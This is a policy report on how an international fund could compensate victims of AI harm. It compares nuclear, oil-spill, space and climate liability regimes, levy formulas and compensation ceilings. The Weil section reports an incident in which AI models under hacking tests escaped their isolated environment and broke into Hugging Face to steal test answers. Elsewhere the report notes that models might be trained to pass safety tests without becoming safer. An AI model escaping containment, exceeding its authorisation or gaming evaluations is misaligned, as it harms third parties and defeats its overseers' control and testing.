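Once a treaty has defined the harm it covers, it has to say who pays first. With most funds, a first payer such as a shipowner uses its own money or insurance before the fund contributes. This keeps the levy down and gives the first payer a reason to be careful. Treaties have put this duty on the operator of a reactor, the registered owner of a tanker and the state that launched a satellite.

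### The reactor operator and nobody else

The 1960 Paris Convention, which covers nuclear accidents in much of western Europe, makes a reactor's operator strictly liable and protects almost everyone else from liability. If a badly made valve causes an accident, victims cannot sue the manufacturer. Under the UK government's text of the convention, the operator cannot recover its costs from the manufacturer either, unless their contract expressly allows it. The operator can also pursue an individual who meant to cause the damage. It must normally insure for at least €700 million, and its government must make up any shortfall below that sum.

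Mohit Abraham's *Nuclear Liability* traces the rule to the United States. Private companies could own reactors there from 1954, and under ordinary law an accident could have exposed every designer and supplier to claims. American suppliers also wanted to sell in western Europe without facing lawsuits there. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 still let victims sue a supplier, but the operator's cover would pay, an arrangement lawyers call economic channelling.

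In 1959 a report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed legal channelling, which bars lawsuits against suppliers altogether. No other industry had protected its suppliers in this way. The report argued that suppliers lose control of a part once they deliver it, and that claimants would otherwise sue suppliers because suppliers were richer. According to the report, operators would keep standards high by buying only from suppliers with good reputations.

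The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary, gives two reasons for making only the operator liable. Insurers can put all their capacity into the operator's policy instead of dividing it among suppliers, and victims avoid long disputes over who was at fault.

According to Tran, Germany and Austria objected during drafting that the convention burdened operators too heavily and put efficiency above justice, because a negligent supplier would escape liability. Both countries, along with Greece, reserved the right to keep other parties liable. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), the Greek reservation requires the operator's insurance or public funds to cover those parties fully. Under that condition, the insurance or public funds would pay any judgment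 a victim won against a careless valve maker.

The objection has since lost support. Germany withdrew its reservation in December 2021, though Greece kept its own, according to the Dutch government's *Protocol to amend the Convention on Third Party Liability*. Austria signed the convention but never ratified it, according to the University of Oregon's *Convention On Third Party Liability In The Field Of Nuclear Energy*, and its 1999 law lets victims sue suppliers. In 2010, India gave operators a right of recourse against suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign companies were reluctant to sell reactors on those terms, and India dropped the rule in December 2025.

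### The shipowner, up to a cap

The oil treaties make the tanker's registered owner, whose name is in a public record, liable up to a cap based on the ship's tonnage. Crew, charterers, managers and salvors are protected from claims unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. The treaties do not protect outsiders, so the Fund can pursue the owner of the dredger that hit the *Marine Honour*.

Under the 1969 treaty, an owner lost its liability cap if it was personally at fault. States later adopted the present test of intent or knowing recklessness in return for higher limits. Poor maintenance alone would not normally meet that test.

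Courts have occasionally found a company's conduct serious enough to remove its protection under the treaty. In 2012 France's highest court held the oil company Total liable for the *Erika* spill, although the treaty normally protects charterers. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court decided that the owner of the *Prestige* could not rely on its cap, and held the insurer liable up to the policy's limit of $1 billion. The insurer refused to pay, and Spain spent years in the English courts trying to enforce the judgment. Getting more money by breaking a cap can therefore be slow, and victims would still need the Fund in the meantime.

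### The launching state and Cosmos 954

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes states liable for damage that satellites cause on the ground, even if a private company owned the satellite. A state is liable if it launched the object, paid for the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, the victim's government can claim the whole sum from any of them. Liability has no cap, and the claimant has to prove fault only if the damage happened in space.

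Governments make these claims through diplomatic channels. If they cannot agree within a year, either side can ask for a three-member claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered debris from its nuclear reactor. Canadian and American teams searched a vast area of the Northwest Territories for months, and some of the fragments they found were radioactive enough to kill. Canada spent almost C$14 million. In January 1979 it claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have had anyway, such as regular salaries. The Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of what Canada had spent.

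The settlement left the main legal questions open. The Soviet Union did not admit liability, and the agreement did not mention the convention. The convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. Nobody had been hurt, so Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged its territory by making the land unfit for use. The Soviet Union never had to accept that clean-up costs count as damage, and no claims commission has ruled on the question.

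This model would spare victims from having to sue an AI developer, but they would depend on their own government to act for them. The United States would also have to accept uncapped liability for companies that it has said it will not protect. Satellites are easier to trace than AI agents, because few states launch satellites and other governments track them. Nobody can identify the liable state without identifying the agent's developer.

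### Trout's case for a nuclear rule

Trout would make the developers of the most capable models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for critical AI occurrences. The criteria for such an occurrence might include the size of the loss, the type of failure, and whether the event involved critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary law would presumably still govern lesser harm.

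The argument for strict liability is that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Trout cites economic research suggesting that the organisation using a model has less influence over the outcome as the model becomes more autonomous. Exclusive liability would reduce litigation and replace many insurance policies with one, as it does in the nuclear industry.

Trout supports the cap partly because insurers would charge prohibitive premiums for unlimited cover of such an uncertain risk. A company's liability is already limited in practice by what it can pay, so Trout argues that a legal cap set well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, should leave victims better off. Trout also thinks that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would lead developers to do less work rather than work more carefully.

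Compulsory insurance would also counteract developers' optimism. Those that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and premiums would make them pay now for a distant risk.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* starts from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. If an employee had done this for the company's benefit, OpenAI would have been liable even if its managers had not been careless. An AI model is not legally an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI was negligent. That would be hard, because OpenAI had taken precautions that were not obviously unreasonable.

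Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would therefore treat the development of the most advanced AI like blasting or keeping wild animals, where the law imposes strict liability because some danger remains however careful people are. That would make it easier to win compensation for ordinary harm, but it would not deal with a disaster too large for the developer or its insurers to pay for. Because the developer would never bear the full cost, the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

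Under the proposed remedy, a court ruling on a smaller accident would compensate the victim and add punitive damages based on the uninsurable risk the developer had taken. Suppose, for example, that each test of a new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and that the developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion.

| Rule | Expected cost of a disaster to the developer and its insurers, per test |
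|---|---|
| Full payment, if that were possible | $10 million |
| Ordinary damages | $1 million |
| Damages capped at $200 billion | $1 million |
| Damages capped at $20 billion | $200,000 |

Ordinary damages leave $9 million of expected harm per test that nobody pays for. If one test in 100 leads to a small but harmful escape, a punitive award of $900 million for each escape would average $9 million per test and cover that amount.

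The chance of disaster is hard to estimate. If it were really 1 in 10,000, the award should be $9 billion rather than $900 million, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between the two. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, an award of $900 million would be 180 times its loss.

Punitive damages also require someone to sue, and Weil notes that Hugging Face did not seem inclined to. Trout proposes a government fee on each training run, which would charge for the same uninsurable risk without requiring an accident or a claimant, but would need an equally uncertain estimate of that risk.

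The two liability proposals also conflict in law. Trout's definition includes events that could easily have caused a catastrophe, so a near miss would fall under the exclusive, capped regime. The Paris Convention bars claims against an operator under any other law, and a similar clause for AI would probably rule out punitive damages. If states want to keep punitive damages as a deterrent, the treaty should leave them to national courts and exclude them from what the fund pays, because careful companies could otherwise end up paying for another company's punishment.

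### Does insurance need a cap?

As the table shows, a liability cap above what a company can pay does not reduce what victims receive. That part of Trout's argument is sound, but it applies less well to the richest developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $2 trillion in 2024, when Trout was writing. A $200 billion cap would protect much of that wealth, while victims of a larger disaster would not be fully compensated.

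The history of nuclear liability also suggests that drafters may set the cap much lower. *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008) explains that the original Paris limit reflected the amount insurers would cover at the time, only 15 million SDR. In 2004 the member states agreed to raise the minimum to €700 million, but the change did not take effect until 2022, partly because operators had trouble finding insurance for that amount.

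Insurers need a limit on their own policies, but the company's liability can still be unlimited. Germany, Switzerland and Japan make nuclear operators liable without limit, and the Paris Convention allows a country that does this to cap only the insurance. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the operator TEPCO owed far more than its insurance covered, and the state provided money so that TEPCO could keep paying. Victims would have received much less from TEPCO if its liability had been limited to the amount of its insurance.

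*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) credits the American nuclear liability cap with making quick compensation possible, but notes that the cap does not limit the harm itself. Strict liability and insurance already in place probably do more to speed up payment. A cap does not help a claimant with a small loss.

Unlimited liability with compulsory insurance up to a fixed sum is probably the better rule for AI. Supporters of caps can object that unlimited liability may ruin a company without adding much to what victims receive. That is a good argument for a utility whose main asset is a wrecked reactor, but a weak one for a company with assets as large as Alphabet's. If states will join only with a cap, a developer that acts recklessly should lose it, as a shipowner does.

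### Developer, adapter, deployer or user

Several companies may shape an AI system before it harms anyone. Suppose a developer trains a model, a software firm adapts it to schedule operations, a hospital in Peru deploys it and a clerk uses it. The system cancels urgent surgery. The patients know the hospital's name, but the fault may lie with the developer, the software firm or the clerk.

Politicians and executives increasingly agree that AI companies should answer for such failures. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* lists Sacks, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, among those who hold this view. They have not agreed on which company should pay. In California, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system acted autonomously,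 according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. It can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York under which the developer would be liable only if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model had been negligent or intended the conduct. The AI system must also have done something that would be wrongful if a person had done it. This is fair to developers, but patients might have to investigate the clerk and the software firm before claiming.

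Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person using it jointly liable, so that a victim could claim the full amount from either. The patients could then choose whom to sue, but the hospital could have to pay for a defect it had no way of finding.

Tran doubts that channelling can work for AI, because many people contribute to a system and the companies nearest the victims are often too small to bear a large loss. That is a good reason not to channel liability to the deployer, but it is less of an obstacle to channelling it to the developer, which is usually larger and easier to identify. When the developer runs a model on its own servers, it should pay first and then recover the money from others at fault, such as a company that removed a safeguard when adapting the model or a hospital that ignored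 a warning.

A company further down the chain could take over this duty, as nuclear law already allows. When fuel moves between sites, another operator can accept liability by written contract, but only if it has a direct economic interest in the material. This condition stops a company from passing the risk to an operator in a country with a lower liability limit. An AI treaty could similarly let a large hospital group replace the developer as first payer if the group had the insurance, and bar transfers to shell companies.

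Kahn reports that strict liability for AI companies might not work, could restrict open-source development, and could push the companies into competition with their own customers. The last is plausible because a developer that has to pay for other firms' mistakes may prefer to run the hospital software itself. A right of recourse reduces this incentive, but a small software firm may not have the money to repay the developer.

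### Open-weight models

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) after publishing them, and other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An insurer could inspect the developer but not the thousands of copies, so it would have trouble setting a premium. If developers were strictly liable for every copy, few would publish their weights. Users in poorer countries who build on free models would be among those who lose out.

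Under nuclear law, the last operator to hold radioactive material remains liable if it is stolen, lost or abandoned. A similar rule for stolen AI models would give developers a strong reason to protect unpublished weights. Publishing a model is different, because the developer has chosen to give it away and others benefit from having it.

A company that runs an open-weight model as a paid service can be the first payer, just as a developer can for its own model. When an unknown person runs the model on a private computer, there may be no first payer, and the fund has to pay from the first dollar, as the international oil pollution fund did after the *Gulfstream* spill. The original developer should repay the fund if it released the model without doing the safety tests the treaty required. Shipping law's recklessness test would be too demanding, because the fund would have to prove what the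 developer knew. Some harmful models will pass every required test, and the fund's contributors would have to bear the cost of the harm they cause.

### What the fund could recover

When the oil Fund pays a victim, it takes over the victim's rights against the shipowner and others who may be liable. An AI fund would need the same power, but the power would be only as useful as the rights victims have. If the treaty copies nuclear channelling and makes only the developer liable, the fund will have no claim against someone who carelessly adapts the developer's system unless the drafters create one.

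| First payer | Recourse the fund needs |
|---|---|
| Developer, exclusively and up to a cap | Against the insurer if it wrongly refuses to pay, and against anyone who intended the harm; a special right against careless adapters and deployers |
| Developer, with a cap that recklessness removes | The same, plus the developer's own assets above the cap |
| Developer, without a cap | Against all its assets, and against careless adapters and deployers |
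| Deployer | Against the developer for faults in the model |
| Developer's home state | Against that state, which needs its own law to recover from the company |
| Nobody, because the operator is unknown | Against the operator if someone identifies it later, and against a developer that skipped the required tests |

These rights are of little use without evidence. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the July attack and still could not tell which model was responsible. They found out when OpenAI identified its own models, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The treaty should require developers and hosts to keep records of what their agents do and to give the fund access to them. Any company that refuses should be presumed liable. The time limit for recourse should run from the day the fund identifies the company, because otherwise a developer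 could escape liability by staying silent until the claim expired.

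## Deciding who pays into the fund

When the first payer's money runs out, or nobody can find a first payer, the fund needs its own money. Existing schemes have raised it from companies, from governments and, after the invasion of Kuwait, from Iraq as the state that caused the damage.

| Scheme | Who pays | What the amount depends on | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil from tankers | Companies that receive oil | Tonnes received | Mostly after a spill |
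| Nuclear accidents (CSC) | Member states | Reactor capacity and, to a small extent, the UN budget scale | After an accident |
| Nuclear accidents in the United States (Price-Anderson) | Reactor operators | Number of reactors | After an accident |
| Climate loss and damage | Mostly wealthy states | What each state offers | In advance |
| COVAX vaccines | Donors | Number of doses | In advance |
| Kuwait war claims | Iraq | Oil revenue | After the war |

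### The nuclear treaty's formula

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) has a national tier and an international tier. For the national tier, the state where the reactor stands must make at least SDR 300 million (about $402 million) available to victims. The state can leave much of this to the operator. In India, for example, the operator is liable for 15 billion rupees and the government adds enough to reach SDR 300 million, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

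If claims exceed the national tier, the member states contribute public money. The state whose courts hear the claims asks the others for it when it needs it, so nobody pays in advance. The treaty, in the IAEA's text, works out each contribution in three steps:

1. Each state owes SDR 300 for every megawatt of its reactors' thermal power, which is the heat they produce.
2. The members add another 10% of the step-one total and divide it according to the UN scale of assessments, the percentages that split the UN's budget mainly by national income.
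3. No state except the one where the accident happened pays more than a set percentage of the total. That percentage is its UN rate plus eight points, and it rises once the members' combined capacity reaches 625,000 megawatts.

Suppose the treaty had only three members, all invented. Arden has many reactors, Brenia has a few and Corva has none.

| | Arden | Brenia | Corva | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
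| Thermal capacity, megawatts | 100,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 120,000 |
| UN rate | 5% | 2% | 1% | 8% |
| Step 1, SDR million | 30 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| Step 2, SDR million | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 3.60 |
| Sum of steps 1 and 2 | 32.25 | 6.90 | 0.45 | 39.60 |
| Owed after step 3, accident in Arden | 32.25 | 3.96 | 0.45 | 36.66 |
| Owed after step 3, accident in Brenia | 5.15 | 6.90 | 0.45 | 12.50 |

If the accident is in Arden, Brenia's limit is 10% of SDR 39.6 million, or SDR 3.96 million. Corva's limit is 9%, far more than it owes. If the accident is in Brenia, Arden's limit is 13%, and its bill falls from SDR 32.25 million to SDR 5.15 million. The treaty does not require the other countries to cover the difference, so the fund shrinks by two thirds.

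These are maximum amounts. If an accident in Arden caused SDR 320 million of damage, the national tier would cover SDR 300 million and the members would owe the remaining 20 million. Each would pay about 55% of its maximum, or SDR 17.6 million for Arden, 2.2 million for Brenia and 0.25 million for Corva. Most of the international money would therefore come from Arden, the country that had the accident.

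Step one always supplies ten elevenths of the total before the limits apply. This fits the IAEA's summary that more than 90% of contributions will come from states with nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Agency put the actual fund at only SDR 117.9 million, or about $158 million, in February 2026.

States without reactors already pay nothing if the UN assesses them at its lowest rate. On 13 January 2026 the members agreed an amendment that would extend this exemption to all states without reactors. The preamble, reprinted in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026), says that a global system can deliver its benefits only if such states join.

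In the example, Corva would save its SDR 0.45 million, and no other state would make up the difference. Brenia's limit would also fall slightly, because it is a percentage of the total. After an accident in Arden, the fund would collect SDR 36.2 million instead of 36.7 million. The loss to victims is small if the exemption persuades more states to join. However, the treaty defines a reactor broadly, so a state with one small research reactor would apparently still have to pay.

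The amendment takes effect only when every member has ratified it. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists 12 members, and Britain had not ratified by April.

### Charging every reactor after an accident

The United States raises far more money at home under the Price-Anderson Act. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance, for which the average site paid about $1.5 million in premiums in 2025, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million for each reactor. That maximum for a single reactor happens to be roughly the value of the CSC's whole international fund.

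With 94 reactors, the charge could raise about $14.85 billion, bringing the total to $15.35 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives $15.5 billion because it counts 95 reactors, including one in California that no longer operates but still belongs to the scheme. A surcharge of up to 5% could add roughly $750 million, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage.

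Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The insurers pay $500 million, leaving $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of 95 reactors. But operators pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so the last of the money would arrive in the fifth year. The limit protects operators from a sudden bill, but victims could wait years unless someone lends the money.

The shared charge is untested, because no accident has ever exceeded the insurance. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost the insurers about $71 million. They paid living expenses to evacuated families at the time, which is good evidence for having insurance in place but doesn't show how well the shared charge would work.

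The charge is the same for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one. It also depends on how the law counts reactors. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as one reactor and owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts owe nothing. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, which would owe nothing even though all six together would produce 462 megawatts. An AI levy that started at a fixed amount of training compute would have the same weakness if a developer could avoid it by building several smaller models.

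In 2007 Congress decided that companies supplying nuclear equipment and services, rather than taxpayers, should pay the American share of the fund under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC). The Department of Energy was still working on the formula for dividing the cost in February 2025, and the industry was worried about how it would do so. A treaty can avoid this delay by charging companies directly, as the international oil pollution funds do.

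### Relying on pledges

The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which states agreed to create at the 2022 climate summit, helps developing countries deal with harm from climate change. It has no formula for contributions. Climate Funds Update (2026) notes that all contributions are voluntary and that states have not agreed on how to keep the fund financed.

| | Amount | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
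| Pledged by 27 contributors | $822 million | 13 May |
| Covered by signed agreements | $592 million | 13 May |
| Paid in | $456 million | 13 May |
| Requested by 119 countries | About $2.8 billion | July |
| Set aside for the first projects | $342 million | July |
| Disbursed | Nothing | 11 November |

The first three figures come from the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* (2026). The requests and the allocation come from the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD, 2026), and the last row comes from AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026).

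Contributors to the climate fund had paid about 55% of what they had pledged, while the oil Fund has collected nearly all of its levies. The comparison is a little unfair because some climate payments are not due until 2028. New pledges have also slowed, from $661 million at the 2023 summit to about $144 million in the next two years.

The fund has paid nothing, although it had $474 million available in July. Its board wanted more time to assess 176 requests and put off the first awards until December. After floods in Nepal in August, the board held a special meeting in October and set aside $20 million. Georg Børsting, a co-chair, told AFP that he did not yet think the decision set a precedent.

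Developing countries argue that climate treaties oblige wealthy states to pay into the Loss and Damage Fund, while wealthy states treat their contributions as voluntary. Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, reports that at the July meeting wealthy states opposed a decision "urging" new contributions and preferred "encouraging". The decision used "urging", but this does not oblige anyone to pay.

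Pledges let a fund start without a treaty, and they might pay for an AI fund's office and some early work. They are a poor way to pay claims, because a victim's compensation would depend on how much governments chose to give that year.

### Before or after the event

Money collected in advance is ready when victims need it. But the fund has to guess how much it will need, and contributors lose the use of money that may sit idle for decades. Collecting after the event avoids both problems, but it works only if the contributors can still pay.

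Oil companies can usually pay after a tanker accident, because it hardly affects the value of the oil business. AI companies may not be able to. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could cause share prices to fall sharply and make credit scarce. Every developer might then be short of money, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans a stake in the companies. Shares in AI companies would be a particularly bad reserve for a compensation fund, because the fund would have to sell them just after an AI disaster.

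A fund could ask for security in advance and cash later. The loss and damage fund holds $26.68 million in promissory notes, which are written promises to pay on demand. The World Bank, which looks after the money, regards them as legally binding and equivalent to cash. Richard Sherman, a South African board member, warned against "spending what we actually don't have". This risk would be greater if the notes came from AI developers, since a bankrupt company's promise is worth little. A bank guarantee would be safer, because the bank would owe the money if the developer failed.

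An AI fund should probably combine a modest cash reserve, guarantees from its largest contributors and the right to charge all contributors more after an incident. The cash could cover early payments, and the fund could borrow against later charges so that victims would not have to wait for yearly instalments, as they might under Price-Anderson.

### Does a shared fund reward carelessness?

A company that shares its losses with competitors has less reason to prevent them. Suppose ten developers pay equal shares into a fund, and one of them could spend $3 million a year on a safeguard that would cut the fund's expected payments by $10 million. The group would gain $7 million, but the developer's levy would fall by only $1 million, so it would lose $2 million by adopting the safeguard.

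Making the developer pay first reduces the problem, and recourse against a developer at fault reduces it further. The CSC allows, but does not require, the state where the accident happened to pass a law to recover the public money from a reactor operator that was at fault. Neither measure has much effect on a developer that a disaster would bankrupt.

The fund can also charge riskier developers more. Suppose it needs $100 million from two developers with equal revenue, and inspectors give the safer one a risk score of 0.8 and the other a score of 1.4. The safer developer pays 0.8/2.2 of the total, or about $36 million, and the other pays about $64 million. Both have a reason to lower their scores, because a lower score reduces a developer's share.

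The hard part is producing a fair score. A fund could base the score on a system's safeguards and test results, as Trout and colleagues propose for insurance premiums. They also suggest that governments share summary results from secret national-security tests that no private inspector could run, such as tests of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Even so, a developer might train its model to do well on the tests without making it safer.

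Basing the score on past incidents is risky because companies would have a reason not to look for incidents if each one they reported raised their levy. OpenAI, for example, found and reported the Medicare breach itself. The fund could instead charge more for incidents that companies had hidden.

Because there are few AI developers, each would have a stronger incentive to be careful. A company that pays a third of the levy bears a third of the cost of its own carelessness, compared with a tenth in the earlier example. Each would also have good reason to watch the others, as the members of a mutual insurer do. But competitors may be reluctant to open their systems to each other, so the fund would need its own inspectors.

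### What to charge AI companies for

Lawmakers in the United States proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, mostly to help workers who lose their jobs. None of the proposals would pay victims of AI, and tax officials have not had to collect any of the taxes. But the proposals are useful evidence of what drafters think they can measure.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. It would cover companies that develop a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model on which others build products, or that sell access to one (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced*, 2026). A company would owe the higher of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).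 Both rates would rise with unemployment.

Taxing both the value of tokens and revenue makes avoidance harder. If a company sold tokens cheaply and earned its money from subscriptions, the revenue tax would still apply. A company could also move income to a related company, so the bill counts some transactions between affiliates as revenue. Taxing tokens by value rather than by number also avoids the problem that different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

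A fund could base contributions on revenue, which companies already report to auditors and tax authorities. But AI income is hard to separate from the rest when a company adds a model to a search engine or an office program. Revenue is also a weak guide to risk. Trout and colleagues rejected it as a measure of how much people use AI, because many users pay nothing and subscribers pay the same however much they use it.

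A fund could charge AI providers by the token, and providers that sell access this way already meter tokens. Token counts follow use more closely than revenue does, but use is not the same as risk. Trout and colleagues' index of AI use grew by roughly 350% a year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of incidents grew by about 100%. The total collected from a fixed charge per token would therefore have grown much faster than the recorded harm. However, the incident index misses a great deal because it relies partly on press reports and company disclosures, and the worst incidents have become more serious.

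**Training compute.** Trout's proposed fee on each training run is the closest equivalent to the CSC's charge on reactor capacity. Reactors are easier to check because each CSC member files a list of them, and the other members have three months to object to it. Nobody keeps such a list of training runs, so the fund would depend on records from developers and the data centres they use. A developer could also avoid the fee by training its model in a country outside the treaty. Compute is a reasonable guide to how capable, and so how dangerous, a new model might be, but a poor guide to how people will use it. The fee's great advantage is that it would charge developers of open-weight models, who may earn nothing from the copies people download.

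A levy on users would raise money in every member state where people use AI, but companies count users differently. Trout and colleagues used figures for weekly users of ChatGPT and monthly users of Google Gemini. A charge per person would be the same for someone who asks one question a week as for someone who runs a hundred agents. It could also lead companies to withdraw free services from poorer countries, where users bring in little money.

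Contributions could also be based on electricity use, because meters already record it. A bill by Representative Andrea Salinas would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour, and Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, quotes a warning from the Tax Foundation, a research group, that other proposals aimed at American data centres could drive investment overseas. An electricity charge might well have the same effect, and it would also fall on data centres not used for AI.

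| Basis | Ease of measurement | How companies could avoid it | Fit with risk | Who probably ends up paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Good, except for bundled products | Moving income to affiliates | Weak | Paying customers |
| Value of tokens | Good where companies sell them | Cheap tokens, expensive subscriptions | Fair for everyday harm | Heavy users, mostly businesses |
| Training compute | Poor without inspection | Training outside the treaty | Fair for catastrophes | Developers and their customers |
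| Users in member states | Fair, if all use one definition | Hiding or misreporting location | Weak | Free users, if services close |
| Electricity | Good | Moving data centres | Weak | All data-centre customers |

Revenue from customers in member states is probably the best main basis for contributions, with a rule for bundled products and an adjustment for risk. A smaller fee on training compute could bring in contributions from open-weight developers. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) similarly combines a main measure with a minor one.

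The rate could be low. If AI companies' revenue in member states were $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.5% would raise $1 billion, and a company with $50 billion of that revenue would pay $250 million. The American bill starts at 3%. Economists at the Brookings Institution have warned that a special tax on AI would slow its adoption, but a rate of 0.5% should slow it much less.

### When most of the payers are in two countries

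The oil Fund's largest source of levies, India, supplies only about a sixth of its money. American companies would probably pay a much larger share of an AI levy, with Chinese companies a distant second if the levy were based on revenue. The United States belongs to the CSC, but the Nuclear Energy Agency lists no nuclear liability treaty for China. An AI fund that could charge only companies based in its member states would have very little money if both countries stayed out.

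A levy on sales in member states would partly solve this. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, proposed something similar in March 2026 to support European culture. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, every commercial provider selling or operating AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies, would pay a share of its revenue into a central fund. Mistral competes with those companies, so Mensch has an interest in making them pay. The idea still fits a compensation fund well, because it does not need the consent of the developer's home government.

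Collection could be difficult. Member states could make payment a condition of doing business, but the United States, which has objected to Australia's levies on online platforms, might retaliate. Member states could instead charge the businesses that buy AI, as the oil Funds charge the companies that receive oil. At 0.5%, a bank that spent $20 million a year on AI services would owe $100,000. This levy would be easy to collect, but it would affect the developer only if customers switched to a safer competitor with a lower levy.

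The United States might join if the treaty limited its share, as the CSC does. The CSC limits a country's share to its percentage of the UN's regular budget plus eight percentage points, unless the accident happened in that country. The United States pays 22% of the UN budget, so its limit would be 30%. Suppose a fund needed $1 billion and American companies would normally owe $700 million. The limit would reduce their share to $300 million and leave the fund with $600 million. To make up the difference, the other contributors would have to pay $700 million instead of $300 million.

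## Setting the ceiling, and what happens when losses exceed it

Contributors want to know the most they might have to pay for one accident, and victims want enough money to cover their losses. Treaty drafters have usually set the ceiling at what insurers and governments would accept, which has often been far below the damage from a major accident. The table compares the damage from four accidents with the treaty money available at the time.

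| Accident | Size of the loss | Treaty money available |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | $235 billion over 30 years, by Belarus's estimate of its own losses | None for foreign victims |
| *Erika*, 1999 | €389 million claimed | €185 million |
| *Prestige*, 2002 | €1,439 million, according to Spain's Supreme Court | €171.5 million |
| Fukushima, 2011 | More than ¥11 trillion paid, or roughly $70 billion | None |

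### What the nuclear treaties promise

Western Europe has the highest treaty ceiling, under the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money to what a reactor operator owes under the Paris Convention. The *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party* (2004), which took effect in 2022, set the current Brussels amounts.

| Damage from one accident | Who pays |
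|---|---|
| Up to €700 million | The operator's insurance, or its government if the insurance falls short |
| €700 million to €1.2 billion | The state where the reactor stands |
| €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion | All member states together |

If a French reactor caused €1.4 billion of damage, the operator would pay €700 million, France €500 million and the members together the last €200 million. National income determines 35% of each member's share and reactor capacity the other 65%. Greece and Portugal belong only to the Paris Convention, so an accident there would bring in no money from other states.

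The ceiling rises when a state joins. If the new member's economy were 10% of the existing members' combined size and its reactor capacity 4% of theirs, it would add about €18 million. The ceiling of the 1992 Fund for oil spills can also rise, from SDR 203 million to about SDR 301 million, if any three members together receive 600 million tonnes of oil in a year. In 2024 the three largest recipients, India, Japan and South Korea, received 528 million tonnes.

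The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) guarantees much less, about $560 million, made up of a national tier of SDR 300 million and an international fund of SDR 117.9 million.

Some countries promise more compensation than the treaties require. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists up to €2.5 billion in Germany and €3.2 billion in the Netherlands. Finland sets no limit on operators' liability for damage inside the country but caps it at €1.2 billion for damage outside. Bulgaria's limit is far lower, at 96 million leva (about €49 million) in its latest entry, from 2011.

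### Chernobyl: every government for its own farmers

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the wind carried fallout across Europe. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris Convention nor the Vienna Convention, the two main nuclear liability treaties, so foreign victims had no treaty under which to claim. Their governments could have argued that the Soviet Union had broken general international law, but none brought a claim.

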